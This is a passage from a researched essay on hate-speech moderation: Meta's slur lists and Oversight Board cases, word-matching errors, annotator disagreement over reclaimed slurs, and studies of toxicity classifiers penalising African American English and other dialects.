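This avoids deleting recipes and surnames, and it suits a word that some older speakers may still use without contempt. But the woman in Warsaw objected to being called the word at all, and Meta's decision still allows that. A new copy of the meme might well stay up too, since the Board's majority said the post would have been allowed without the slur.

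Meta's two decisions are hard to reconcile. In Poland, it left the word off the list partly because people had used it neutrally and a ban could catch harmless posts, but in Kenya it listed a word that many people were already using as ordinary political criticism.

### Whom Meta consults

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) told Meta to seek regular advice, country by country, from the minorities whom slurs target. The Board repeated this recommendation in the Polish and Kenyan cases. In June 2025, Meta promised to involve outside groups early in each annual audit, mainly through its Trusted Partners. Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* describes these as a network of more than 400 organisations and researchers in 113 countries.

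By the end of 2025, Meta had asked partners in high-risk countries to suggest words to add, and it planned to consult them about disputed entries. Asking only for additions makes the lists longer, so someone also has to ask local speakers which existing entries have become harmless or taken on another meaning, as "tugeges" had.

The network's record is another reason for caution. *Safety at Stake* (2023), by Internews, a media-support organisation that had joined the programme, found that Meta never answered some partners' reports. One partner complained that replies could take five months. Organisations treated this way may not put much effort into the next request for advice.

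### When software matches the wrong word

Even a carefully researched entry can cause mistakes when software matches it against posts. In January 2021, people in Devon noticed that Facebook was removing posts about Plymouth Hoe, a landmark whose name comes from an old word for a sloping ridge. The software had apparently mistaken "Hoe" for a slang insult. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes how people added punctuation or dropped the "h" to get their posts through, and anyone who wanted to use the insult could have done the same.

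Facebook apologised, but the problem returned later that year in a New York gardening group with more than 8,000 members. A member answered a question about the best weeding tool with "Push pull hoe!", and Facebook told them they had broken its rules on bullying and harassment. The company apologised again and added human moderators to check automated decisions about such words. The entry for "hoe" needed to list all its common harmless meanings, because an exception for Plymouth would not have helped the gardeners.

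Filters that search for a sequence of letters anywhere in a text can flag harmless words that contain an offensive one. This is called the "Scunthorpe problem", after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. Matching only whole words fixes it in English, but this is harder in some other languages. In Burmese, "kalar" is a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent, and the everyday words for a chair, a camel and a chickpea begin with it. Burmese writers do not put a space between every pair of words, so the software first has to work out where each word ends.

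A word list also has to account for grammar. Polish nouns change their endings, so a filter that searches only for the whole word "murzyn" misses the plural "murzynów". If it accepts any word starting with those letters, it also catches the chocolate cake "murzynek". In Kikuyu, the beginning of the noun changes, so a filter looking for words that start with "tugege" misses the singular "kagege". Someone who knows the language has to write out the forms of each entry and test them on ordinary text before the software starts removing anything.

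### Lists made by translation

Research like Meta's takes time and needs staff who know each language, so developers often translate an existing list instead. HurtLex, the collection that Sabadin and colleagues used, began as a list of hurtful Italian words compiled by the linguist Tullio De Mauro. Its makers looked up the meanings of these words in databases that link words across languages, and collected the words with the same meanings in other languages. They therefore did not need a team of native speakers for each language.

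Meta relied more on people when it built toxicity lists for some 200 languages for No Language Left Behind, its 2022 machine translation project. Professional translators started from an English list and could add local terms that had no English equivalent. The lists were meant to detect offensive words that appeared in a translation but not in the original. A list that is good enough for that comparison can still cause many mistakes if a platform uses it to delete posts.

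Translation tends to preserve what a word refers to but lose the contempt it expresses. For example, a database that links the Spanish insult "zorra" to the animal will translate it as "vixen" or "fox", neither of which is an equivalent insult. Such a mismatch may explain why Sabadin and colleagues found "people" in the English version of HurtLex. Combining lists from several languages can also cause an offensive word in one language to match a harmless word in another, such as the Swedish "slut", which means "end".

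Translation also misses insults that have no counterpart in the source language. Translating an English list would not produce "tugeges", because no English slur for an ethnic group is based on staring in puzzlement. It would also miss "chamar", a caste name that people in India have long used as an insult against Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste system. A translated list can give researchers words to investigate, but speakers of the language still need to remove the harmless ones and add the local insults.

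### What an entry should record

These failures suggest that a list should hold more than a word and a one-line definition. The table shows how a fuller entry for "tugeges" might have looked in early 2025, using facts from the Board's decision. The last three rows are suggestions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forms | tugege, tugeges; singular kagege |
| Senses | Confused people; Kikuyu voters seen as unthinking; anyone who votes out of blind loyalty |
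| Region and language | Kenya; a Kikuyu word on the Swahili list |
| Dates | Spread in 2022; listed in January 2024 |
| Outside views | State agency declined to ban it in 2023 and advised against using it in 2024 |
| Known harmless uses | Criticism of voters, parties and political loyalty |
| People to consult | Kikuyu speakers and other Kenyans, from rival political camps |
| Action | Human review |
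| Next check | Before the 2027 election campaign |

The entry should also record how many example posts staff examined, the dates of those posts and how staff found them. A later auditor could then tell whether the evidence came from a single campaign. When the people consulted disagree, the entry should keep both views, as the Board did when it published the minority's objections to listing "murzyn".

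The harmless uses of a listed word need as much research as the abusive ones. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary who fought British rule. Meta removed it for containing "chamar", part of his name. It also removed a comment in which an Ecuadorian called a friend "my cholo". "Cholo" can be an insult to Indigenous and mixed-race people, but Ecuadorians often use it with affection. Meta restored both after the Board took up the cases. If the list entries had recorded the surname and the friendly use, moderators would have had grounds to keep the video and the comment up.

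### When a match should lead to review

Software should remove a word automatically in a given market only if a recent random sample of posts from there shows that nearly every use is abusive. If a listed word appears in 20,000 posts a month, automatic removal would delete 2,000 harmless posts every month even if only 10 per cent of uses were harmless. Reading all 20,000 posts instead may be too expensive to do for every word, but it is easier to justify for a few disputed ones.

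A moderator should review a match if the word is also a name, food, tool or place, if its meaning is changing, or if members of the targeted group disagree about it. "Murzyn" and "tugeges" meet this test. For a word like "hoe", which is harmless in most posts, reviewing every match would waste moderators' time, so the software should look for other signs of abuse before sending them a match.

An approaching election can justify a stricter rule, because moderators may not be able to keep up if violence breaks out. The Board accepted Meta's decision to act early in Kenya but warned that automatic removal could suppress political speech. A platform can limit the harm by setting an end date for the stricter rule and withholding strikes until a person has checked the post.

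Moderators who handle appeals also need a way to challenge the list. In the Kenyan case, the moderator upheld the removal while the definition was out of date, and Meta reconsidered the word only after the user took the case to the Board. Several successful appeals over the same word should prompt a review of its entry. Auditors should also sample the posts the software has removed, because when it deletes a word on sight, most harmless uses of that word will be among those posts.

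## Labelling examples: whose judgment counts

Before Meta lists a word, its staff judge at least 50 posts. Developers train a toxicity classifier on thousands of such judgments, which it learns to reproduce. If most annotators read a friendly greeting as an insult, training raises the toxicity score for that greeting and others like it. Testing rarely exposes the mistake, because developers usually check the scores against labels from the same kind of annotator, so flagging the greeting counts as correct.

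Annotators also have much room to apply their own standards. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) uses a common definition, under which a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. People differ over what is unreasonable and what would make them leave, so the scores depend on whom the developers ask. Several studies of this problem examined Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but newer classifiers and guard models also learn from labelled examples.

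### Telling annotators who might be writing

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on two widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive as other tweets. The researchers suspected that annotators were judging AAE without recognising it as a dialect, so they ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

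They showed 1,351 tweets, some of them in AAE, to three separate groups of workers and collected five ratings per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which a program had estimated from its vocabulary, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked the third group to consider the author's likely race directly. Everyone answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

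| What workers had to go on | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information clearly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on workers' own reactions.

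This change is easy to make and has a large effect, but the effect doesn't prove that the new ratings were more accurate. About 75 per cent of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A worker who learns that a tweet is in AAE might also excuse real abuse, and the published percentages do not separate abusive tweets from harmless ones. A builder who copies the method should therefore include some abusive AAE posts and check that annotators still mark them as harmful.

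### What annotators believe

Annotators' opinions also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts: five prejudiced against Black people, five in AAE and five with ordinary swearing. They then answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard set that measures racist beliefs, such as the belief that racial inequality doesn't exist.

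People who scored higher for racist beliefs were much less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist (0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that belief scores and ratings share about a third of their variation for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 per cent for the AAE posts. The evidence that racist beliefs lead annotators to miss abuse is therefore far stronger than the evidence that such beliefs lead them to over-flag dialect, although Sabadin and colleagues cite the two results together.

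Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, though the researchers had expected white annotators to rate them as more offensive. Political views mattered more in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the difference in racism ratings was especially large when a post contained the reclaimed form of the n-word. Balancing annotators by race but not by politics could therefore still produce skewed labels.

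Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with these ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak and the difference between them fell just short of statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect one group's view more than the other's.

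### The same posts in five countries

Annotators may also miss abuse because they don't know the word. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts labelled by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country judged whether each post was hateful, and the majority decided that country's label.

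One post sneered at a "pikey", a British slur for Travellers, and most annotators in every country except Australia labelled it hateful. Another post used a slur for Aboriginal Australians, and most annotators in the United States and Singapore did not label it hateful. A company that used only American annotators would have trained its classifier to miss that post.

The panels from all five countries gave the same label to only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8 per cent, from 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain. Any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts, so the researchers also drew pairs of panels at random from all 25 annotators, ignoring nationality. These pairs agreed on about 81 per cent of posts. Nationality had a real effect, but on average it added only about two percentage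 points to the disagreement expected between any two panels of this size.

Singapore's labels differed most from the others, possibly in part because its annotators came from a different recruitment company. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by annotators' opinions on divisive subjects. Hiring local annotators helps with unfamiliar slurs, but it won't resolve disagreements about sarcasm.

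### Hiring annotators from the targeted group

The usual remedy is to ask members of the group that a word or comment concerns. Goyal and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested this with American annotators who were African American, LGBTQ, or neither. All three groups rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites, and each comment got five ratings from each group.

The groups' average toxicity ratings were very similar. The LGBTQ group was slightly more likely than the third group to call comments toxic, and the African American group did not differ significantly from the third group. But disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. On about 12 per cent of comments, each community group's ratings differed from the third group's by at least one point on a four-point scale.

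For example, one commenter sarcastically predicted that people would call a man who had shot two police officers "mentally ill" rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five annotators in the third group called this toxic, and none of the African Americans did. Another commenter complained that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African Americans called it toxic, and nobody in the third group did. A system trained only on the third group's labels would learn to over-flag comments like the first and miss comments like the second.

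The researchers then trained one classifier on each group's labels and measured how often it scored a randomly chosen harmful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. On HateCheck, the rate was 79 per cent for the LGBTQ group's classifier, 75 per cent for the third group's and 71 per cent for the African American group's. On a set of news comments, the African American group's classifier did best and the LGBTQ group's did worst. But general annotators had labelled those comments, so a classifier that had learned a minority's view would do worse on this measure for disagreeing with them.

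One community's labels did not reliably help another. The African American group's classifier was better than the third group's at recognising harmless comments that contained the word "Muslim", but worse when they contained "gay" or "queer". The test also provides little evidence about dialect or reclaimed slurs, because many of the comments were by people talking about these groups rather than by members talking among themselves.

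Hiring annotators from a targeted group also means paying people to read abuse about themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited the exposure by choosing comments so that Perspective rated no more than 30 per cent of them as likely to be toxic.

### When members of the group disagree

Chance and colleagues tested the remedy on reclaimed slurs. Their dataset, IYKYK (short for "if you know, you know"), contains 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word ("bitch"). About half came directly from Twitter and most of the rest from DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to trick hate-speech detectors.

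The 21 annotators belonged to the groups that the words target, and each chose one word to work on. Six people judged the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. One sentence in the paper swaps the last two figures, but the table of results confirms the figures given here, with 900 answers per question for the b-word and 600 for the f-word.

Annotators said whether each use was derogatory, whom it targeted and what the writer was doing. If the writer belonged to the group, they classified the use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

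The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If pairs of annotators disagree on 30 per cent of posts when chance would produce 40 per cent, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.40, or 0.25. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree completely, 0 when they disagree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they disagree more often than that. Researchers generally consider 0.80 high.

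| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Alpha: is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Alpha: what kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Would report if the author is in-group | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Would report if the author is out-group | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Average gap from Perspective, in-group author | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Average gap from Perspective, out-group author | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

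Alpha was no higher than 0.33 on any question. The annotators disagreed even about posts they might have been expected to condemn together. When they imagined an outsider writing the n-word and said whether they would report it, alpha was −0.06. The answers split 54 to 46, and two annotators disagreed roughly half the time, about as often as they would have if they had answered at random in those proportions.

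Many answers changed depending on who was assumed to have written the text. For identical text containing the n-word, 24 per cent of answers favoured reporting it when the author was assumed to be in-group, and 54 per cent when the author was assumed to be out-group. An annotator who sees only the text has to guess who wrote it, and labels that don't record this guess mix judgments about in-group authors with judgments about out-group authors.

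Chance and colleagues compared these answers with Perspective by measuring the gap between the share of annotators who would report each post and the service's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 if the post's author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was a member of the group. Perspective gave every n-word post a score of at least 0.40, so in effect it treated Black users as outsiders. But the two gaps were almost equal for the f-word, and for the b-word Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the in-group reading.

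Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why group membership did not lead them to agree. One trans interviewee did not feel entitled to reclaim the f-word, which they regarded as a word for gay men who are not trans. An annotator of b-word posts was uncomfortable judging those that also insulted groups the annotator did not belong to. Other disagreements came more from missing context than from values. For example, two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

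The researchers recruited a small, unusual sample through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, gave the annotators no training, and do not claim that the results represent these communities. With six annotators, one person's answer moves the share by 17 percentage points. The study had no out-group annotators, so it cannot show whether outsiders would have agreed more or judged worse. It does show that a builder cannot treat the majority view of a handful of members as the community's view.

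### What a 5 to 4 vote hides

Suppose nine women judge a post in which one woman greets another with the b-word, and five of them would report it. A majority vote would label the post "harmful" in the training data, the same label it would give a threat that all nine condemned.

That label depends partly on who happened to be on the panel. If five-ninths of all the women the builder could have asked would report the post, a new panel of nine would reach the opposite verdict about 37 per cent of the time.

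The vote may also hide a division between groups. Suppose four of the five women over 40 voted to report the post, but only one of the four younger women did. Interviewees in the IYKYK study described a similar difference between generations, with older speakers using the b-word mainly as an insult. In this example, the majority label makes the older women's reading the rule for everyone, and it would have been reversed if one older woman who voted to report had been replaced by a younger woman who voted not to.

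Under the usual training method, the model's error is smallest when its score matches the label. Majority vote sets the label at 1, whereas keeping the actual share sets it at 0.56. If the model learned the label perfectly, a platform that removed posts scoring above 0.7 would delete this greeting under majority vote but leave it up if the label were the actual share.

### Four ways to use the answers

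Majority vote works well for posts on which nearly everyone agrees, and it gives developers a single answer to test against. When people disagree about a post, the result can depend as much on the voting rule as on the votes. In the IYKYK study, the gap between Perspective and the in-group reading of the n-word was 0.74 when a majority had to favour reporting a post, but 0.27 when one vote for reporting was enough.

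Keeping the distribution of annotators' labels preserves their disagreement. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) describes systems whose scores reflect the share of annotators who would consider a text hateful, and Goyal and colleagues trained their classifiers on such shares. A platform could then send posts with middling scores to human reviewers. But the share still depends on who is on the panel. If 13 of 100 annotators belong to the group that uses a word and find it harmless, and the other 87 find it offensive, the score will be 0.87.

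To avoid outvoting a minority in this way, a builder can train a model to predict each group's answers separately. In the invented example, the predictions would be 0.80 and 0.25, which shows where the division lies. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which models that predicted individual annotators' answers were better even at predicting the combined label. It also describes "jury learning", in which the builder specifies the make-up of a panel and the model predicts its verdict.

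These methods need many annotators from each group, since five women over 40 cannot represent all women over 40. Someone also has to decide which group's prediction to use for each post. Choosing by the poster's identity would require collecting or guessing it, and Chance and colleagues oppose predicting identity because that would support surveillance.

The opposite approach is to settle the question in written instructions before labelling starts. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave them all the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech. Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement. On a scale interpreted much like alpha, it was 0.78 with the guidelines, compared with 0.20 for personal judgment and 0.15 with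 the short definition.

High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines themselves may be wrong. If every use of the n-word counts as hate speech under the guidelines, annotators can agree almost perfectly while mislabelling thousands of friendly posts. Still, the people affected by a written rule can read it and object, whereas nobody can inspect the personal standards behind a majority vote.

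A platform enforcing one policy would do best to collect personal judgments before writing its labelling instructions. Members of the targeted group, in larger numbers than IYKYK had, would label a sample of posts without guidance and explain their answers. Their disagreements would show which questions the policy has to settle, and annotators could then label the full set using the finished instructions. Developers should keep every individual answer, because a post that still divides annotators under detailed instructions probably needs a clearer rule or a human reviewer.

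If the finished system will receive only the text of a post, the instructions must also specify whether annotators should assume the author is an insider, assume the author is an outsider, or mark the post as undecidable. Otherwise each annotator will guess, and the classifier will learn the average of their guesses.

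## Testing whether harmless dialect is flagged

A classifier trained on skewed labels may flag harmless posts in a dialect more often than harmless posts in standard English, a difference some researchers call a dialect penalty. The obvious test is to run posts in both varieties through the system and count the flags. Researchers who did this for African American English (AAE) in 2019 found large gaps. A gap alone doesn't establish a dialect penalty, because one set of posts may contain more of the content the system is meant to detect.

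### The 2019 results

Sap and colleagues, who also tested the effect of telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect, began with two sets of labelled tweets. The first, from 2017, had 24,783 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. The second, from 2018, had about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these. A program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first set and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the second. The correlations were much weaker for "hate speech" (−0.06) and "hateful" (0.14).

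The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets held back from training. The table shows how often each classifier applied a label to tweets that the annotators had not given that label. "White-aligned" tweets are worded like tweets from mostly white neighbourhoods.

| Training set and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
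| 2017, hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 2018, abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018, hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The penalty was very large for the milder labels but small or reversed for hate speech. A platform that used these classifiers to remove only hate speech would therefore have had a much smaller problem than one that used them to remove anything offensive.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the penalty. The 2017 classifier got 94.3 per cent of AAE tweets right, compared with 87.5 per cent of white-aligned ones, but only because annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. With a total error rate of 5.7 per cent on AAE tweets, at most about 12 per cent of them can have lacked that label.

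Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. On average, the 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7 per cent probability of being offensive, and white-aligned tweets 18.5 per cent. In another collection, users had stated their race in a survey, so the comparison didn't depend on a program's guess about dialect. The averages there were 20.0 per cent for tweets by Black users and 13.5 per cent for tweets by white users, a smaller gap.

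In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simple classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, including the two above. They ran each classifier on samples from two groups of tweets. According to the same program, the users in the first group (1.1 million tweets) mostly wrote in AAE, and those in the second (14.5 million) mostly wrote white-aligned tweets.

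| Training set and who labelled it | Label | AAE users' tweets | White-aligned users' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, researchers | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 2016, activists | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2017, crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 2017, researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
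| 2018, crowd workers | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% |

All five classifiers gave at least one negative label to AAE users' tweets more often than to white-aligned tweets. Only one label showed the opposite pattern. The classifier trained on the researchers' 2016 set marked white-aligned tweets as racist slightly more often, though it rarely used that label. The classifier trained on the second set, which feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled, still marked AAE users' tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

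### How a program decides that a tweet is in AAE

Both studies relied on a program that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues released in 2016. Blodgett's team took tweets with location data and used the United States census to look up the racial make-up of the neighbourhood each came from. The program learned which words were associated with each group, and it uses them to estimate how closely a new tweet resembles that group's language. Tweets with high AAE scores contain spellings and grammar that linguists had already documented in AAE, so the program does detect features of the dialect.

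The program can still misclassify short texts. One example in *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) is a tweet consisting only of "Smh", internet shorthand for "shaking my head", which the program rated as 90 per cent likely to be AAE.

A more serious problem is that the same word can raise both a tweet's AAE score from the dialect program and its toxicity score from the classifier. Davidson and colleagues found the form of the n-word ending in "-a" in 2.25 per cent of AAE users' tweets and 0.15 per cent of white-aligned users' tweets. Because this word raises both scores, they would correlate even if no other feature of the dialect affected the toxicity score. Later studies such as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) have the same problem because they use the same program to identify AAE.

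To check the effect of such words, Davidson and colleagues repeated the test using only tweets that contained that form of the n-word. The gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the crowd workers' 2017 labels called 57.8 per cent of the AAE users' tweets hate speech, compared with 64.5 per cent of the white-aligned users' tweets. It called most of the rest offensive, so it flagged about 99 per cent of both groups' tweets. Among tweets containing the b-word, however, the 2018 classifier labelled 7.4 per cent of AAE users' tweets hateful, compared with 2.7 per cent of white-aligned users' tweets. A few words therefore account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

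### Why flag rates cannot settle the question

The AAE tweets might also have covered different topics or contained more real abuse. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects, and noted that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. The assumption is reasonable, but their result depends on it. The invented figures below show two situations with identical flag rates. Each row describes 1,000 posts.

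| Situation | Dialect | All posts flagged | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More abuse in the AAE sample | AAE | 200 | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| | Standard English | 80 | 32 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 5% |
| Equal abuse in both samples | AAE | 200 | 32 of 40 | 168 of 960 | 17.5% |
| | Standard English | 80 | 32 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 5% |

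In both situations the system flags 20 per cent of the AAE posts and 8 per cent of the others. In the first, it flags harmless posts at the same rate in both groups, and the gap comes from a larger share of harmful posts in the AAE sample, perhaps because someone collected it by searching for insults. In the second, a harmless AAE post is three and a half times as likely to be flagged as a harmless post from the other group. Only the false-positive rate distinguishes the two situations, and calculating it requires someone to judge which posts are harmless.

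Researchers still skip this step. Ghimire ran toxic-bert, an older open classifier, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. He then assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and reported the share flagged as a false-positive rate. He lists this assumption as a limitation, but without it the rates measure only how often the classifier flagged tweets in each group.

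The judgments also have to be right. Sap and colleagues calculated false-positive rates from the original annotators' labels, so the rates leave out any friendly AAE tweet that annotators had wrongly marked as offensive. The true penalty may therefore have been larger than the table suggests.

Whether a flag is an error also depends on the platform's rule. If friendly AAE posts contain more swearing than other friendly posts, a classifier that flags all swearing will flag more of them, even if it reacts to nothing else in the dialect. Those flags are correct on a platform that bans swearing, but on one that bans only hate they are mistakes, and AAE speakers receive more of them. The 2017 dataset's "offensive" label covered profanity whether or not it hurt anyone, so some of what looks like bias in the classifiers may come from applying a broad label correctly.

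### Separating swear words from grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, examined which features of AAE lead classifiers to flag tweets. They trained newer classifiers on the 2017 and 2018 datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's program had rated at least 90 per cent likely to be AAE. In about 6,000 of these tweets, they then replaced swear words with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

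Rewording these tweets to remove swear words cut the share that the 2017 classifier labelled offensive from 96.2 to 64.1 per cent. The 2018 classifier's "abusive" labels fell from 67.8 to 51.0 per cent, and its "hateful" labels from 27.9 to 5.5 per cent. But the reworded tweets were still flagged far more often than the full set of AAE tweets, of which the 2017 classifier labelled 28.5 per cent offensive. Some of the remaining flags may be due to imperfect editing, since only 78 per cent of the 50 tweets checked had lost every swear word and kept their meaning.

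To test grammar, the researchers searched for tweets containing phrases typical of AAE, such as "he be", which describes something a person does regularly, and "finna", meaning "about to". These tweets were flagged about as often as the rest. The 2017 classifier labelled between 25 and 29 per cent of them offensive, depending on the grammatical feature.

This suggests that grammar has little effect, but the study compared AAE tweets that had a listed phrase with AAE tweets that didn't, and the second group could have other features of the dialect. Harris and colleagues recommend that future work compare each construction with its standard equivalent. Grammar and vocabulary can also be hard to separate. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him", so replacing the swear word also removes the construction. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 per cent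 for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent.

### Written and spoken AAE

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools on written and spoken English. Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, an open classifier, score toxicity. The other three, Flair, VADER and TextBlob, estimate whether a text is positive or negative. The texts were 500 tweets, captions from 634 YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with Black Americans and with white people from Ohio. The researchers counted how often each text used expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech, which has more than 1,800 entries.

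On Twitter, the highest-scoring fifth of texts had Perspective scores of at least 0.25 if they contained none of these expressions and at least about 0.55 if they contained one or more. When the researchers held constant other features, including swear words and parts of speech, more expressions still meant higher Perspective scores in tweets, captions and interviews. On Twitter, though, swear words had nearly four times the effect. In a version of Detoxify designed to reduce bias, the expressions had a significant effect on scores for captions and interviews but not for tweets. VADER and TextBlob, which follow hand-written rules about words, were generally less biased than the tools that had learned from examples.

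Resende and colleagues also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score contained more of the listed expressions in 77 per cent of pairs and fewer in 12 per cent. In the film reviews, the figures were 48 and 37 per cent.

However, the dictionary count is a poor measure of dialect. Both the Black interviewees and the white Ohioans used about one listed expression per sentence, so the list must include many phrases that other Americans use too. The study shows that certain expressions raise toxicity scores, but because nobody labelled the texts as harmful or harmless, it doesn't show that a platform would wrongly remove more AAE posts. Some of the differences also mattered much less at 0.55, the threshold that earlier research had suggested for toxicity scores.

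One of the paper's examples contains no swear words. Detoxify gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76. The classifier may simply handle any unfamiliar spelling badly, so the difference doesn't prove that it penalizes dialect.

### Matched prompts and a control for typing errors

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, designed a more up-to-date test that can tell these explanations apart. The classifiers from 2019 and 2022 were research models rather than a platform's own system, and Perspective is about to close. Kim and colleagues tested three filters that screen written requests to image generators: NSFW-T and LatentGuard, which are open research models, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service.

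The test started with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image descriptions in standard American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each in five other varieties of English. All versions of a description describe the same picture, so topic and amount of abuse cannot explain differences in how often each variety is flagged.

| Variety | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts flagged |
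|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singapore | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English, but only half as many in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service flagged at most 0.25 per cent of harmless prompts in any variety. Its weakness, which a test of over-flagging alone would not have shown, was missing harmful prompts. It did so slightly more often in AAE and Jamaican English than in standard English.

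As a control, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until each was as far from the original as the dialect version, measured by a language model's numerical representations. If a filter flags text only because it is unfamiliar, the errors should raise its flag rate as much as the dialect does. For NSFW-T they had almost no effect, so nearly all of the 17-point rise for AAE came from something specific to the rewritten text. For LatentGuard, typing errors alone raised the rate by 3.1 points, which accounts for most of its 4.3-point rise on harmless AAE prompts. Typing errors also account for more than half of the drop in OpenAI's detection of harmful Jamaican prompts.

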